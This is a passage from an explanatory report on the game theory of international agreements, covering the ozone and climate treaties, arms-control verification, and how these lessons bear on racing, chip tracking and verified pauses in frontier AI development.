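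He also described the reverse, where people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires in particular cases. Drafters of constitutions often settle for this. The summit declarations are agreements of this kind, since 91 endorsers can favour trustworthy AI while meaning very different things by it. An agreement on a particular action is more useful to someone who wants a rule, because it specifies what to do without requiring the parties to agree on why.

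Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They were concerned with a division between researchers who worked on present harms, such as discrimination, and those who worked on long-term dangers from much more capable systems. Each group tended to see the other as a distraction. Stix and Maas proposed that the two cooperate on selected policies that both had reason to want, while still disagreeing about which problem mattered more. The June 2026 open letter on DNA screening did something similar in practice. Its signatories presumably disagree about how capable AI will become, but compulsory screening makes sense whichever of them is right.

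Leaving reasons unstated works best when the parties disagree about the diagnosis or the goal but can still agree on an instrument. It helps much less when they must decide who gives up what. If one government wants more vaccine doses and another would have to give them up, their interests conflict, and not stating their reasons does not produce more doses. Sunstein was also writing about judges, who have to decide the case in front of them, whereas a government that cannot get a result it likes may leave without one.

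Leaving reasons unstated can also cause trouble later. Suppose one government joins a limit on AI development because it fears an accident, while another joins to slow down a rival. Once the rival catches up, the second government loses its reason to stay. Rules for new technology also need revising, which is hard without knowing what they were for. If someone used AI to redesign a dangerous DNA sequence, governments that had agreed only on a list of sequences would have to decide whether they meant to control just those sequences or anything that could do the same harm.

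## Why states stay out of agreements that would benefit them all

Once governments agree on the terms of an agreement, each must still decide whether to join, and staying out may let it free-ride. A country outside a treaty to protect the ozone layer, for example, gets the same protection from ultraviolet light as its members.

The economist Mancur Olson set out the general problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). His dictionary article *collective action* (2008) gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imported crops. A farmer who pays no dues to the group lobbying for the tariff still gets the higher price, and one farmer's dues are unlikely to decide whether the tariff passes. The incentive to act weakens as the group grows, because a member who acts alone gets only a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten identical members, and a millionth in a group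 of a million. Members of a small group also affect each other noticeably, so they have reason to bargain.

Large groups need what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed. Farm organisations in the United States, for instance, recruit most of their members by taking the dues out of rebates that farmers get from associated cooperatives and insurers. Olson also expected the burden to be shared unequally, because the member that wants the benefit most may provide some of it alone, and the others then have no reason to add anything. He called this the "exploitation of the great by the small" and saw it in military alliances.

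Not everyone accepts that larger groups are more likely to fail. Oliver (2014), in *Paradox of Group Size*, points out that they also have more resources and more people who might contribute. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* describes laboratory experiments with groups of up to 100 people, in which large groups provided a shared benefit much as small ones did, even though one person's contribution made almost no difference. So group size can't be the whole explanation, and what each member stands to gain or lose also matters.

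### How many countries an agreement can hold

Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, turned Olson's conjecture into a model that takes account of both. He looked for self-enforcing agreements, meaning agreements that each party wants to join and keep although no higher authority compels it. There are N identical countries, and each either contributes to a shared benefit or does not. If z of them contribute, the payoffs are

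bz for a country that does not contribute, and

−c + dz for a country that does.

Here c is the cost of contributing, b is what each contributor adds to the payoff of a country outside the group, and d is what each contributor adds to the payoff of a country inside it. The model covers only values that produce a many-player prisoners' dilemma, in which the group does best if everybody contributes.

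If the countries face this choice year after year, they can threaten to punish any country that stops cooperating. The harshest threat, as in Fearon's model, is to end all cooperation for good. If governments believed this threat and cared enough about the future, it would hold together a group of any size. But Barrett points out that governments can always renegotiate. After a violation, they would all be better off resuming cooperation, so nobody has reason to believe they would carry out the threat.

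A limited punishment is easier to believe. The violator contributes for one year while the others contribute nothing, and then everyone resumes. During that year there is only one contributor, so each of the punishing countries gets b. If they skipped the punishment and went straight back to full cooperation, each would get −c + dN. They will therefore punish only if

b ≥ −c + dN, which means N ≤ (b + c)/d.

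A country gets the same payoff from punishing a violation however large the group is, but its payoff from forgiving one rises with each additional member. In a large enough group, the others would rather overlook one violation than give up everybody's contributions for a year. Each country can foresee this and stop contributing without fear of punishment, so the agreement collapses. Barrett also shows that a milder punishment, in which only some of the others stop contributing, cannot sustain cooperation in a larger group.

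| b | d | c | (b + c)/d | Largest group that can sustain full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.33 | 2 countries |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 4 countries |
| 1 | 1 | 149 | 150 | 150 countries |

With b = 2, d = 3 and c = 10, the payoffs create a dilemma only for groups of six or seven, so with a limit of four, full cooperation always fails. With c = 149, 150 countries could all cooperate, but each would give up 149 to receive 150, a net gain of only 1. If the same 150 countries had the payoffs in the top row, each would give up 4 for a net gain of 446, but they could not sustain full cooperation.

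Barrett concludes that worldwide cooperation is easiest where it gains countries little beyond what they would get by acting separately. If members barely come out ahead, one departure makes the whole effort pointless, so the rest will actually stop, whereas members that gain a great deal will carry on without the country that left. A problem can be grave and the gains from cooperation still small, if most countries would deal with it on their own anyway.

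### Staying out without breaking a promise

In a second version of the model, Barrett assumed that countries always keep the agreements they sign. Each country first chooses whether to sign. The signatories then decide together whether to contribute, while each outsider decides for itself. The table below shows the results for five countries with b = d = 3 and c = 4.

| Signatories | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all five |
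|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 22 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 33 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 44 |
| 5 | 11 | – | 55 |

A lone signatory would lose 1 by contributing, so it doesn't contribute. Two signatories get 2 each, and neither wants to leave, because the other would then stop contributing and both would get nothing. But a third country gets 6 by staying out and 5 by joining, so it stays out. The agreement therefore stops at two members, and the five countries together get 22 instead of the 55 they would get if all of them contributed.

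No state in this example has broken a promise, which bears on a scholarly dispute about why states usually comply with their treaties. Abram and Antonia Chayes credited a norm of compliance, while Downs, Rocke and Barsoom suspected that most treaties require little. Barrett shows that even if the norm is as strong as the Chayeses thought, it does not oblige any state to sign. He also argues that an agreement that can stop members from leaving can easily stop them from cheating, since the worst a cheating member can do is act as if it had left.

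### What happens when the assumptions change

Models of this kind often predict agreements with very few members. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) shows that in a standard model of climate policy, where countries choose how much to cut emissions, no more than three will join an agreement, whatever the costs and benefits of cutting. Many real treaties have far more members, so the standard model must leave something out.

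This explanation leaves out differences between countries. A large country may gain enough to act alone, as Olson expected. Harstad reports that differences often make agreements smaller, but that countries that gain a lot can pay some of the others to join.

Karp and Simon (2012) argue in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* that earlier models predicted small agreements because they assumed that the cost of each further cut in emissions rises at a steady or increasing rate. If that rate can slow down, an agreement of any size can be stable. In one of their examples, countries that burn coal can switch to gas, which is cheap but only partly cuts emissions, or to solar power, which eliminates them but is expensive.

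Suppose, for illustration, that a complete cut by one country is worth 1 to every country. Gas achieves half of that for 0.6, and solar costs 5.2. Ten countries that have agreed on solar get 10 − 5.2 = 4.8 each. If one leaves, the remaining nine switch to gas because it leaves them better off, and the country that left gets 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, less than if it had stayed. If gas were not an option, the nine would keep using solar, and the largest stable agreement would have six members. Karp and Simon stress that such results are sensitive to the exact numbers. If solar costs 5.55, each of the ten gets 4.45 and would rather leave, and the only stable agreement is between two countries using gas. They also cite laboratory experiments that moderately support the prediction of low participation.

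Harstad also considers how long an agreement lasts. Countries that expect to renegotiate soon invest less in clean technology, because a country that has invested can cut emissions cheaply and will face pressure to cut more. If one country refuses to join, the others may sign a short agreement in the hope that it will join the next one. In the meantime they invest little and emit more, which harms the country that stayed out. The prospect of this harm makes staying out less attractive, so more countries join at the start and sign a long agreement.

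The size of this effect depends on how much the solution relies on new technology. Suppose a payoff in the next period is worth 90% of the same payoff today. An agreement can then have up to 21 members under Harstad's formulas if the cost of expanding clean energy rises as fast as the cost of using less energy, but only 4 if it rises twice as fast.

Asking less of members can also help. In the standard model, members choose cuts that take full account of each other's interests. If they give those interests only a tenth of the weight, each member cuts less for any given number of members, but up to 21 countries will join instead of three. With 21 members, each cuts as much as each of the three would have, because cuts also grow with membership, and the total is seven times as large.

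In the variations, as in Barrett's model, a country stays in an agreement if it would lose more from how the others respond to its departure than it would save by leaving.

### Ozone and climate

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gives countries a further reason to stay in. It restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals that damage the ozone layer and were once common in aerosol cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. Every UN member state has joined it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions from industrialised countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011.

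Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the two treaties fared differently mainly because the United States expected to gain from the Montreal Protocol and lose from the Kyoto Protocol. American officials estimated that ozone depletion would cause more than five million extra deaths from skin cancer by 2165, and controls looked cheap by comparison. The United States would have benefited from cutting its own CFCs even if no other country cut theirs. It had already banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, and its production of aerosols containing them fell by nearly 95%.

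So the United States was not in a prisoners' dilemma over ozone. It was not in one over Kyoto either, since influential studies suggested that it would lose even if every party complied, a situation closer to deadlock. Sunstein claims only that officials acted on those estimates, not that the estimates were right. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, concluded that the world as a whole should gain if countries made the cuts as cheaply as possible. If both views are correct, the winners could in theory have paid the United States to take part. But it was one of the richest countries and the largest emitter, so paying it would have been very hard to defend.

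The Montreal Protocol also penalises countries that stay out. Its members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with them, and it threatens to extend the ban to products made with those chemicals. Sanctions often lack credibility because they hurt the countries that impose them. But Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, explains that this threat was credible because members worried about leakage, the movement of production to countries outside the treaty. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, gave the same warning when it came out in support of international controls. The threat was effective enough that members had not needed to ban products made with CFCs. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the other members hinted at trade restrictions, which also worked.

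A country outside the agreement loses little from such a trade ban when few others have joined, but a great deal when most of its trading partners have. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that linking trade to a shared benefit produces, at best, a coordination game, in which every country may join but all can also end up waiting for others to go first.

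Kyoto had no comparable measure. Magraw (2008) criticises Sunstein for underrating how many more activities contribute to climate change than to ozone loss, and that difference matters for trade as well as costs. Almost every product causes some emissions, so a similar ban would have covered most of world trade. Barrett thought it virtually impossible to calculate the emissions caused by each import. The EU has since introduced a carbon charge on imports, but only for a limited range of goods such as steel, cement and fertiliser.

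Poorer countries had less reason than rich ones to give up CFCs. The Montreal Protocol gave them ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to cover their costs. In Barrett's view, these payments also made it fair to threaten poorer countries with sanctions. *Who will win the ozone game?* argues that developing countries could have bargained for more, and that the ten-year delay made the agreement less stable. Kyoto set no emissions limits for developing countries, including China and India, although rich countries could earn credits by paying for projects that cut emissions there.

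Montreal also became stricter over time. The original text only required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs. In 1990 the members agreed to phase them out, and in 2016 they agreed to cut a group of substitutes that do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. By 2007, according to Sunstein, global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95%. Kyoto, by contrast, weakened. Harstad counts 37 countries that committed themselves to cuts, but Japan and Russia accepted no new limits after 2012. Nearly every country has joined its successor, the Paris Agreement of 2015, but each chooses its own pledge, which is not legally binding.

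In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, Barrett (2009) credits the Montreal Protocol's success to its credible sanctions and well-designed enforcement, while Sunstein gives more weight to costs and benefits. Costs and benefits explain why the United States wanted a treaty, while the trade ban and the fund help explain why poorer countries joined it and production did not move to them. A trade ban copied into another treaty would be much weaker if no large group of producers already wanted the cuts.

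### Total effort, weakest links and restraint

Emissions add up, so a tonne cut by one country does as much good as a tonne cut by any other. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that the outcome of other shared problems can depend on whoever does least or whoever does most. Later writers added cases in which countries need to refrain from doing something.

| What decides the outcome | Example | Usual obstacle |
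|---|---|---|
| Everyone's total effort | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Each country bears its full cost but gets a small share of the benefit |
| The weakest participant's effort | Eradicating smallpox | Some countries lack the means |
| One actor's effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Who pays, and who decides how to do it |
| Mutual restraint | Not testing nuclear weapons | One country may gain by being the exception |

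Smallpox shows how much easier a problem can be to solve when no country gains from defecting. No government wanted smallpox at home, and the last countries to have it gained as much as anyone from getting rid of it, but some of them lacked money, staff or peace. Other countries had a selfish reason to help, because as long as the disease was spreading in one country, travellers could carry it to all the others, and every country had to keep vaccinating. Between 1967 and 1979 the eradication campaign cost about $300 million, roughly a third of it from international sources. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

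The remaining smallpox problem is mostly one of restraint. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially keep samples of the virus, and nobody else is supposed to make or hold any. Screening DNA orders supports that restraint, but a buyer turned away by one supplier can try another.

### Racing and restraint in frontier AI

Frontier AI combines several of these problems. A single company or institute could find a better way to test models for dangerous behaviour and publish it for everyone. Protecting powerful models from theft depends more on the participant with the weakest security, since a thief needs only one copy. Limiting how capable systems become or how fast companies develop them requires mutual restraint.

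Free-riding is less of a barrier to such a limit while few states can build the most capable systems. If only the United States and China could do so, neither could keep racing for long while the other held back, because the other would start racing again. In Barrett's model two countries can always sustain cooperation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* makes a similar point about any two parties that can coordinate. Other countries would benefit from the lower risk without contributing, but this would not undermine the agreement as long as they could not build such systems themselves.

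The prize for winning is the more serious obstacle. Some people expect that the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI could gain a military or economic lead that others could never close. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 3 to each of two states, and that in a race the winner gets 5 and the loser gets nothing. If their chances are even, the race is worth 2.5 to each, so both prefer mutual restraint to a race. Each would still like to race while the other holds back, so this is a prisoners' dilemma. But if each government puts its own chance of winning at 70%, the race looks worth 3.5 to both. They are then in deadlock, and neither wants an agreement. The two estimates cannot both be right, since they add up to 140%, but each government acts on its own estimate.

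The risk of an accident makes restraint more attractive. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the race ends in a disaster that leaves both states with nothing. A government that otherwise expects a 70% chance of winning then values the race at 0.8 × 0.7 × 5 = 2.8, and prefers mutual restraint. In this example, restraint becomes the better choice once the risk exceeds about 14%. A shared view of the danger could therefore do more to secure an agreement than better penalties, unless the governments also see winning as the best protection against that danger.

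A decisive lead would also weaken enforcement where the states are only in a dilemma. The punishments in Barrett's model work because the violator still needs the others' cooperation the following year, but a state that has pulled far enough ahead might not need it. Deterrence would then depend on whether its rival could detect and respond to a secret effort before it succeeded.

Whether AI can give anyone a decisive lead is uncertain. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, but this did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. If rivals can copy a new system within months, being first is less valuable and mutual restraint looks better by comparison. However, governments may race because they think a decisive lead is possible, whether or not it is.

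Companies within one country face a similar dilemma, but their government can impose a rule on all of them at once. However, a government that thinks it is in a race may not want to slow its own companies down.

Free-riding would become a larger problem as the ability to build powerful AI spreads. Each additional capable state would have to decide whether to accept limits that the others already observed. It would be in a similar position to the third country in the five-country example, which gets 6 outside the agreement and 5 inside it. Restraint by the leaders would also help the rest catch up. Similarly, Europe overtook the United States as the main source of CFC emissions after the American ban on CFC aerosols.

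With more competitors, any one of them is less likely to gain a decisive lead, which could turn a deadlock back into a dilemma that inspections and penalties can help to solve. But *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can work faster by taking fewer precautions, and finds that adding teams can raise the risk of disaster.

Misuse would depend increasingly on the least careful country, because anyone refused a dangerous service in one place could look for it in another. If a government lacked the means to prevent this, the smallpox campaign suggests that other countries could pay for its controls. If it was unwilling, they would need something to withhold from it, as the Montreal Protocol's members had. Advanced chips are a candidate because few companies can make them, but withholding them would put pressure on a country only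 while it could not make its own or buy them elsewhere.

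## Checking that others keep their word

A state that limits its own use of a technology risks having a rival secretly ignore the same limit. Verification, the means by which parties check that others comply, is meant to reduce that risk. It has to expose a serious violation early enough for the others to respond, but it does not have to catch every violation. Its cost and intrusiveness must also be acceptable to all the parties.

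How early a state must detect cheating depends on what the agreement limits. Suppose a battleship takes three years to build and a rival needs two years to build one in response. The rival then has a year to notice the construction. If a secret weapon takes six months to develop and the response takes five, the rival has only one month to notice. In Fearon's model, cheating becomes more tempting the longer the other side takes to detect and respond to it.

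Governments can watch each other without permission, using satellites, spies and intercepted messages. They can also cooperate by declaring what they own and admitting inspectors. Cooperation usually reveals more, which is why governments resist it.

### Why a state with nothing to hide may refuse inspectors

A state can ease its rival's fear of cheating by letting the rival monitor it, so that fear alone may not explain why states so often refuse arms control. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a state that could arm and a rival that watches it. The rival rewards restraint by conceding more in whatever dispute the two have, and withdraws the reward if it catches the state arming.

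Such a deal must deter cheating without revealing too much about the state being watched. The chance of detection must be high enough to make cheating unattractive, and higher still if the state could arm quickly or would gain a lot by doing so. But inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. If they learn too much, the watching state does better by using the information than by keeping the deal.

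Suppose inspections need at least a 60% chance of detecting cheating to deter it, but any inspection with more than a 50% chance would show the rival how to destroy the inspected state's permitted missiles. Then no inspection system satisfies both sides. If a new method revealed less about the missiles, the safe limit might rise to 70%, and any system with a 60% to 70% chance of detection would work.

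In the model, the two states could always reach a deal if inspections gave away no military secrets, however tempting it was to cheat. With good enough monitoring, a state that cheated would get no bigger head start than it could have had without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of arming in the meantime. Coe and Vaynman treat the cost of inspections as negligible next to the cost of weapons.

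They test the argument on three periods that together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. One is the dispute over Iraq before the 2003 war. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Office. Inspectors needed access to that office because it hid weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether an inspection request would endanger the regime. The US government mostly took the obstruction as proof that he had weapons.

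The recordings are unusually direct evidence of what a government feared. Coe and Vaynman's stronger conclusion, that the war would not have happened without this problem, is harder to accept. American law had supported Saddam's removal since 1998, and some officials wanted him gone whatever the inspectors found.

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain objected that inspectors would discover its shortage of military supplies, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

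During the Cold War, the United States first proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised that they could not accept such inspections either. The 1987 treaty instead allowed continuous monitoring at one missile factory on each side. A sensor at the Soviet factory could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both sides understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

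### Technologies that look the same in civilian and military use

The British worry about airliners is an example of a wider problem. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that nearly every technology is dual-use to some degree, so dual use alone cannot explain why states control some weapons and not others. It suggests that two features matter. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which depends on things like size, production methods and how fast an owner could convert the technology from one use to the other. This determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, because inspectors of a widespread technology will see many secrets unrelated to the agreement.

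| | Few uses | Used throughout the military or the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements met few technical obstacles | Warships, aircraft, artillery: states checked limits from outside or restricted the inspections |
| Military version hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

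Nuclear power shows why the second feature matters. The plant that enriches uranium for a reactor can also enrich it for a bomb, so inspectors need to go inside. But a nuclear plant is isolated from the rest of a country's forces, so they learn little there about its tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

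Satellites have neither advantage. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, the Soviet side repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to check this. Inspections could have helped, but the Reagan administration thought they would reveal too much, because so many military and commercial systems relied on satellites by then. Three rounds of talks ended without a ban.

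Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapon technologies, which made 29 cases because some changed category over time. Only five cases were both hard to recognise and in wide use, and the only agreement among them was the Biological Weapons Convention. This fits their argument, but five cases is a small sample, and states may have had other reasons to avoid limits on, say, motor vehicles.

The two studies also differ on why talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964 but similar talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the missiles had changed. By 1972 they stood in underground silos and no longer resembled the rockets that launched spacecraft. Both explanations can be right, because satellites can help verify a freeze only if the missiles look different from other rockets and the photographs are good enough to show it.

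Vaynman and Volpe predict that efforts to control artificial intelligence will face "insurmountable challenges". Military and civilian AI may differ only in their code, and AI is spreading through both the armed forces and the economy. But this prediction is an extrapolation, because their data exclude components such as microprocessors and technologies that merely improve other weapons, and much of AI belongs in one of those groups.

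It also applies mainly to agreements that forbid military AI and allow civilian AI. If a rule stopped everybody from training models above a certain size, inspectors would not need to tell the two apart. Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers could have banned all motor vehicles in the 1930s, which would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones. Nobody would have accepted the economic cost. A limit on the largest AI models would cost much less than that, but a limit on AI in general might not.

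### Chemical weapons and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, has one of the most thorough inspection systems of any treaty. Its members declare their weapons and the factories that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors from a permanent organisation in The Hague watch the weapons being destroyed and visit civilian plants. In 2023 the organisation confirmed that members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared.

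Chemicals are hard to inspect because many ingredients of nerve agents have ordinary industrial uses. It helped that chemical weapons had only a small role in most armed forces, so inspections revealed little else about those forces. According to Vaynman and Volpe, inspections of civilian industry were more sensitive, and the chemical industry pressed for limits to protect its trade secrets.

The system works best for what governments declare. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up a large stockpile, but inspectors kept finding gaps in its declaration, and investigators later concluded that its forces had used chemical weapons again. For such cases, the convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and that member may not refuse. No member has ever used this right, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*.

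The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. Members can complain to the UN Security Council, and since 1987 they have exchanged annual reports on their laboratories, though many do not send one. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not establish the truth until the 1990s.

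Starting in 1995, the members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to fill this gap. The draft would have required them to declare certain laboratories and accept visits, and would have allowed investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, and the negotiations collapsed. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined violator and would expose the country's defensive research and its drug companies' secrets.

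Vaynman and Volpe would expect the same inspections to be both too weak and too revealing, as these two objections claim, when a technology is hard to recognise and in wide use. A weapons maker can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample, in the same tanks that a vaccine maker uses, and can clean the tanks before an inspector arrives. An inspector who visits a vaccine maker may learn a good deal about the vaccine. The United States did have secrets to protect. In September 2001, The New York Times revealed that government agencies had been running secret biodefence projects, including one in which the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Supporters of the protocol, who included most of America's allies, thought that a right to investigate suspicious outbreaks would still have been better than none.

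Members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the treaty, including its verification, and asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but it missed that date. Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the ban, which covers 189 countries, still had no independent inspection body in November 2026. The scope of any new measures was also still under discussion. Later that month Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, argued that the measures should cover threats to agriculture and equipment as well as risks that AI creates.

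### What outsiders can see of AI development

AI algorithms are as easy to hide as bacteria, but training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips. The buildings, electricity and cooling these chips need make them hard to conceal, as with nuclear power. Most proposals for verification therefore start with the chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides inspectors' work into three tasks: stopping known data centres from breaking the rules, keeping newly made chips from going anywhere else, and finding the chips that are already hidden.

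They expect watching known data centres to be manageable. Inspectors could install cameras, measure the power that chips use and the data that passes between them, and rerun part of a declared training run to see whether they get the same result. If doubts remained, the inspectors could switch the chips off.

Controlling new chips also looks feasible because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. An authority with access to these firms could record each chip and track it to a data centre.

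The hardest task is finding chips that are already in circulation. The research organisation Epoch AI used public records and satellite images to identify data centres that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, and a government with spies and legal powers could find many more. Epoch also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, and attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Most of these remaining chips are probably doing ordinary work, but if only 1% of the world total stayed hidden, that would be about 200,000.

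Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. Smaller data centres are hard to distinguish from ordinary buildings. This limit matters more each year because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability. If training a dangerous system takes 100,000 H100s today and the requirement halves every year, 10,000 would be enough in a little over three years, and satellites could miss the project. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips will fail before the other two kinds of control do.

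The assessment is purely technical. It does not cover whether a government would tolerate foreign inspectors in its data centres, although willingness to accept inspectors decided most of the historical cases. It also leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors.

### Research, efficiency gains and copied models

If an agreement limited only chips, researchers could keep finding ways to get more from the chips they had. Scher, who works at an institute that favours halting the most advanced AI development, asks how governments could check whether others were obeying a ban on such research. His example is a draft treaty against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

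Research leaves much less evidence than a large training run. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the improvements behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. A cluster that small is less than a thousandth the size of what a satellite can reliably find, and Scher knows of no method that could locate every such cluster in the world.

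Checking is easier than this suggests, for two reasons. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wants to advance the frontier has to test its ideas on more chips, which makes the team easier to find. The number of people who can do this work is also limited, and Scher roughly estimates it at tens of thousands in total.

Scher therefore relies mainly on people, and most of his 28 possible methods come from police work, intelligence and industrial regulation. Governments could reward whistleblowers and offer asylum to their families. An international judge could issue search warrants. Auditors could work full-time inside AI companies, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. Scher says some of the methods are not ready for use and others may turn out to be undesirable. He guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between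 1% and 10% of its previous level, but acknowledges that this is speculative.

Many of these methods would expose what companies and governments want to keep secret. One of them might avoid this problem, as the missile sensor did. An AI system would check a company's code for forbidden research and give inspectors only a yes or no answer. Both sides would need to be sure that the system had checked all the code and that nobody had tampered with the system or tricked it.

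Copied models are even harder to check for. A trained model is a set of numbers that fits on a few storage devices, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Inspectors can watch the company that made it, but if a thief copies the file or the company publishes it, they cannot confirm that every copy is gone. Scher therefore classes his measures against the spread of models as prevention, not as verification in the usual sense.

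AI may also take over much of the research. AI systems doing this work would be easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, particularly if they ran on consumer hardware. But monitoring them closely would raise fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people.

### How long a pause could last

An agreement can also become harder to verify while everybody is complying with it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other, that both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumed capability work on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, because part of its earlier progress came from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

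Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project that starts later can move faster. The follower would need 8.6 months to catch up if it started one year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it started two years in. The leader therefore has less time to discover a violation as the pause goes on, even though the gap between the two countries' models has not changed.

Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter a violation. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that breaks the agreement undetected gets 3.2. If the other side finds out in time, it resumes development as well, and both get 1. With a probability of detection q, compliance is at least as good as cheating when

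q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5, which means q ≥ 0.7/2.2 ≈ 0.32.

In the model, a 32% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating. The less time there is to detect a violation, the more intensive monitoring has to be to provide that chance. If monitoring would uncover a violation m times a month on average, the chance of at least one discovery in w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence requires m × w to be at least 0.383. This monitoring costs each country 27 × m. A country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so it will pay for m only up to 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that level, w has to be at least 6.9 months. After 18.9 months of the pause, the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. From then on, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the pause is worth.

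| Version of the example | Catch-up time the agreement needs | Last month in which it can work |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research and verify it | 5.4 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never works |
| The leader needs two months to resume development | 8.9 months | 10.9 |
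| Computing power doubles every three months, not six | 6.9 months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | 6.9 months | Never works |

Joint safety research makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, so the countries will give up more to protect it and have less reason to break it. Unlike the other figures, 31.8 months marks the point after which the model no longer applies. The planned pause lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 it would end before a cheating country could catch up.

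None of these dates is a forecast. Gan chose the payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the 12 months in which the follower can respond if the leader cheats, and he says there is no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control. He took the assumed speed of AI progress from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model also treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive, even though in the example the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first once the pause ended.

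Different assumptions can change the result completely. The main example assumes that governments see the danger as fairly mild. If Gan instead uses the scenario's own estimate, an 80% chance that a race ends in catastrophe, the leader would at first rather stay paused than answer a violation by racing. Its threat to race is then empty, and the agreement can work only between months 6.1 and 10.4. With a lower estimate of 28%, the agreement works for just the first few days unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

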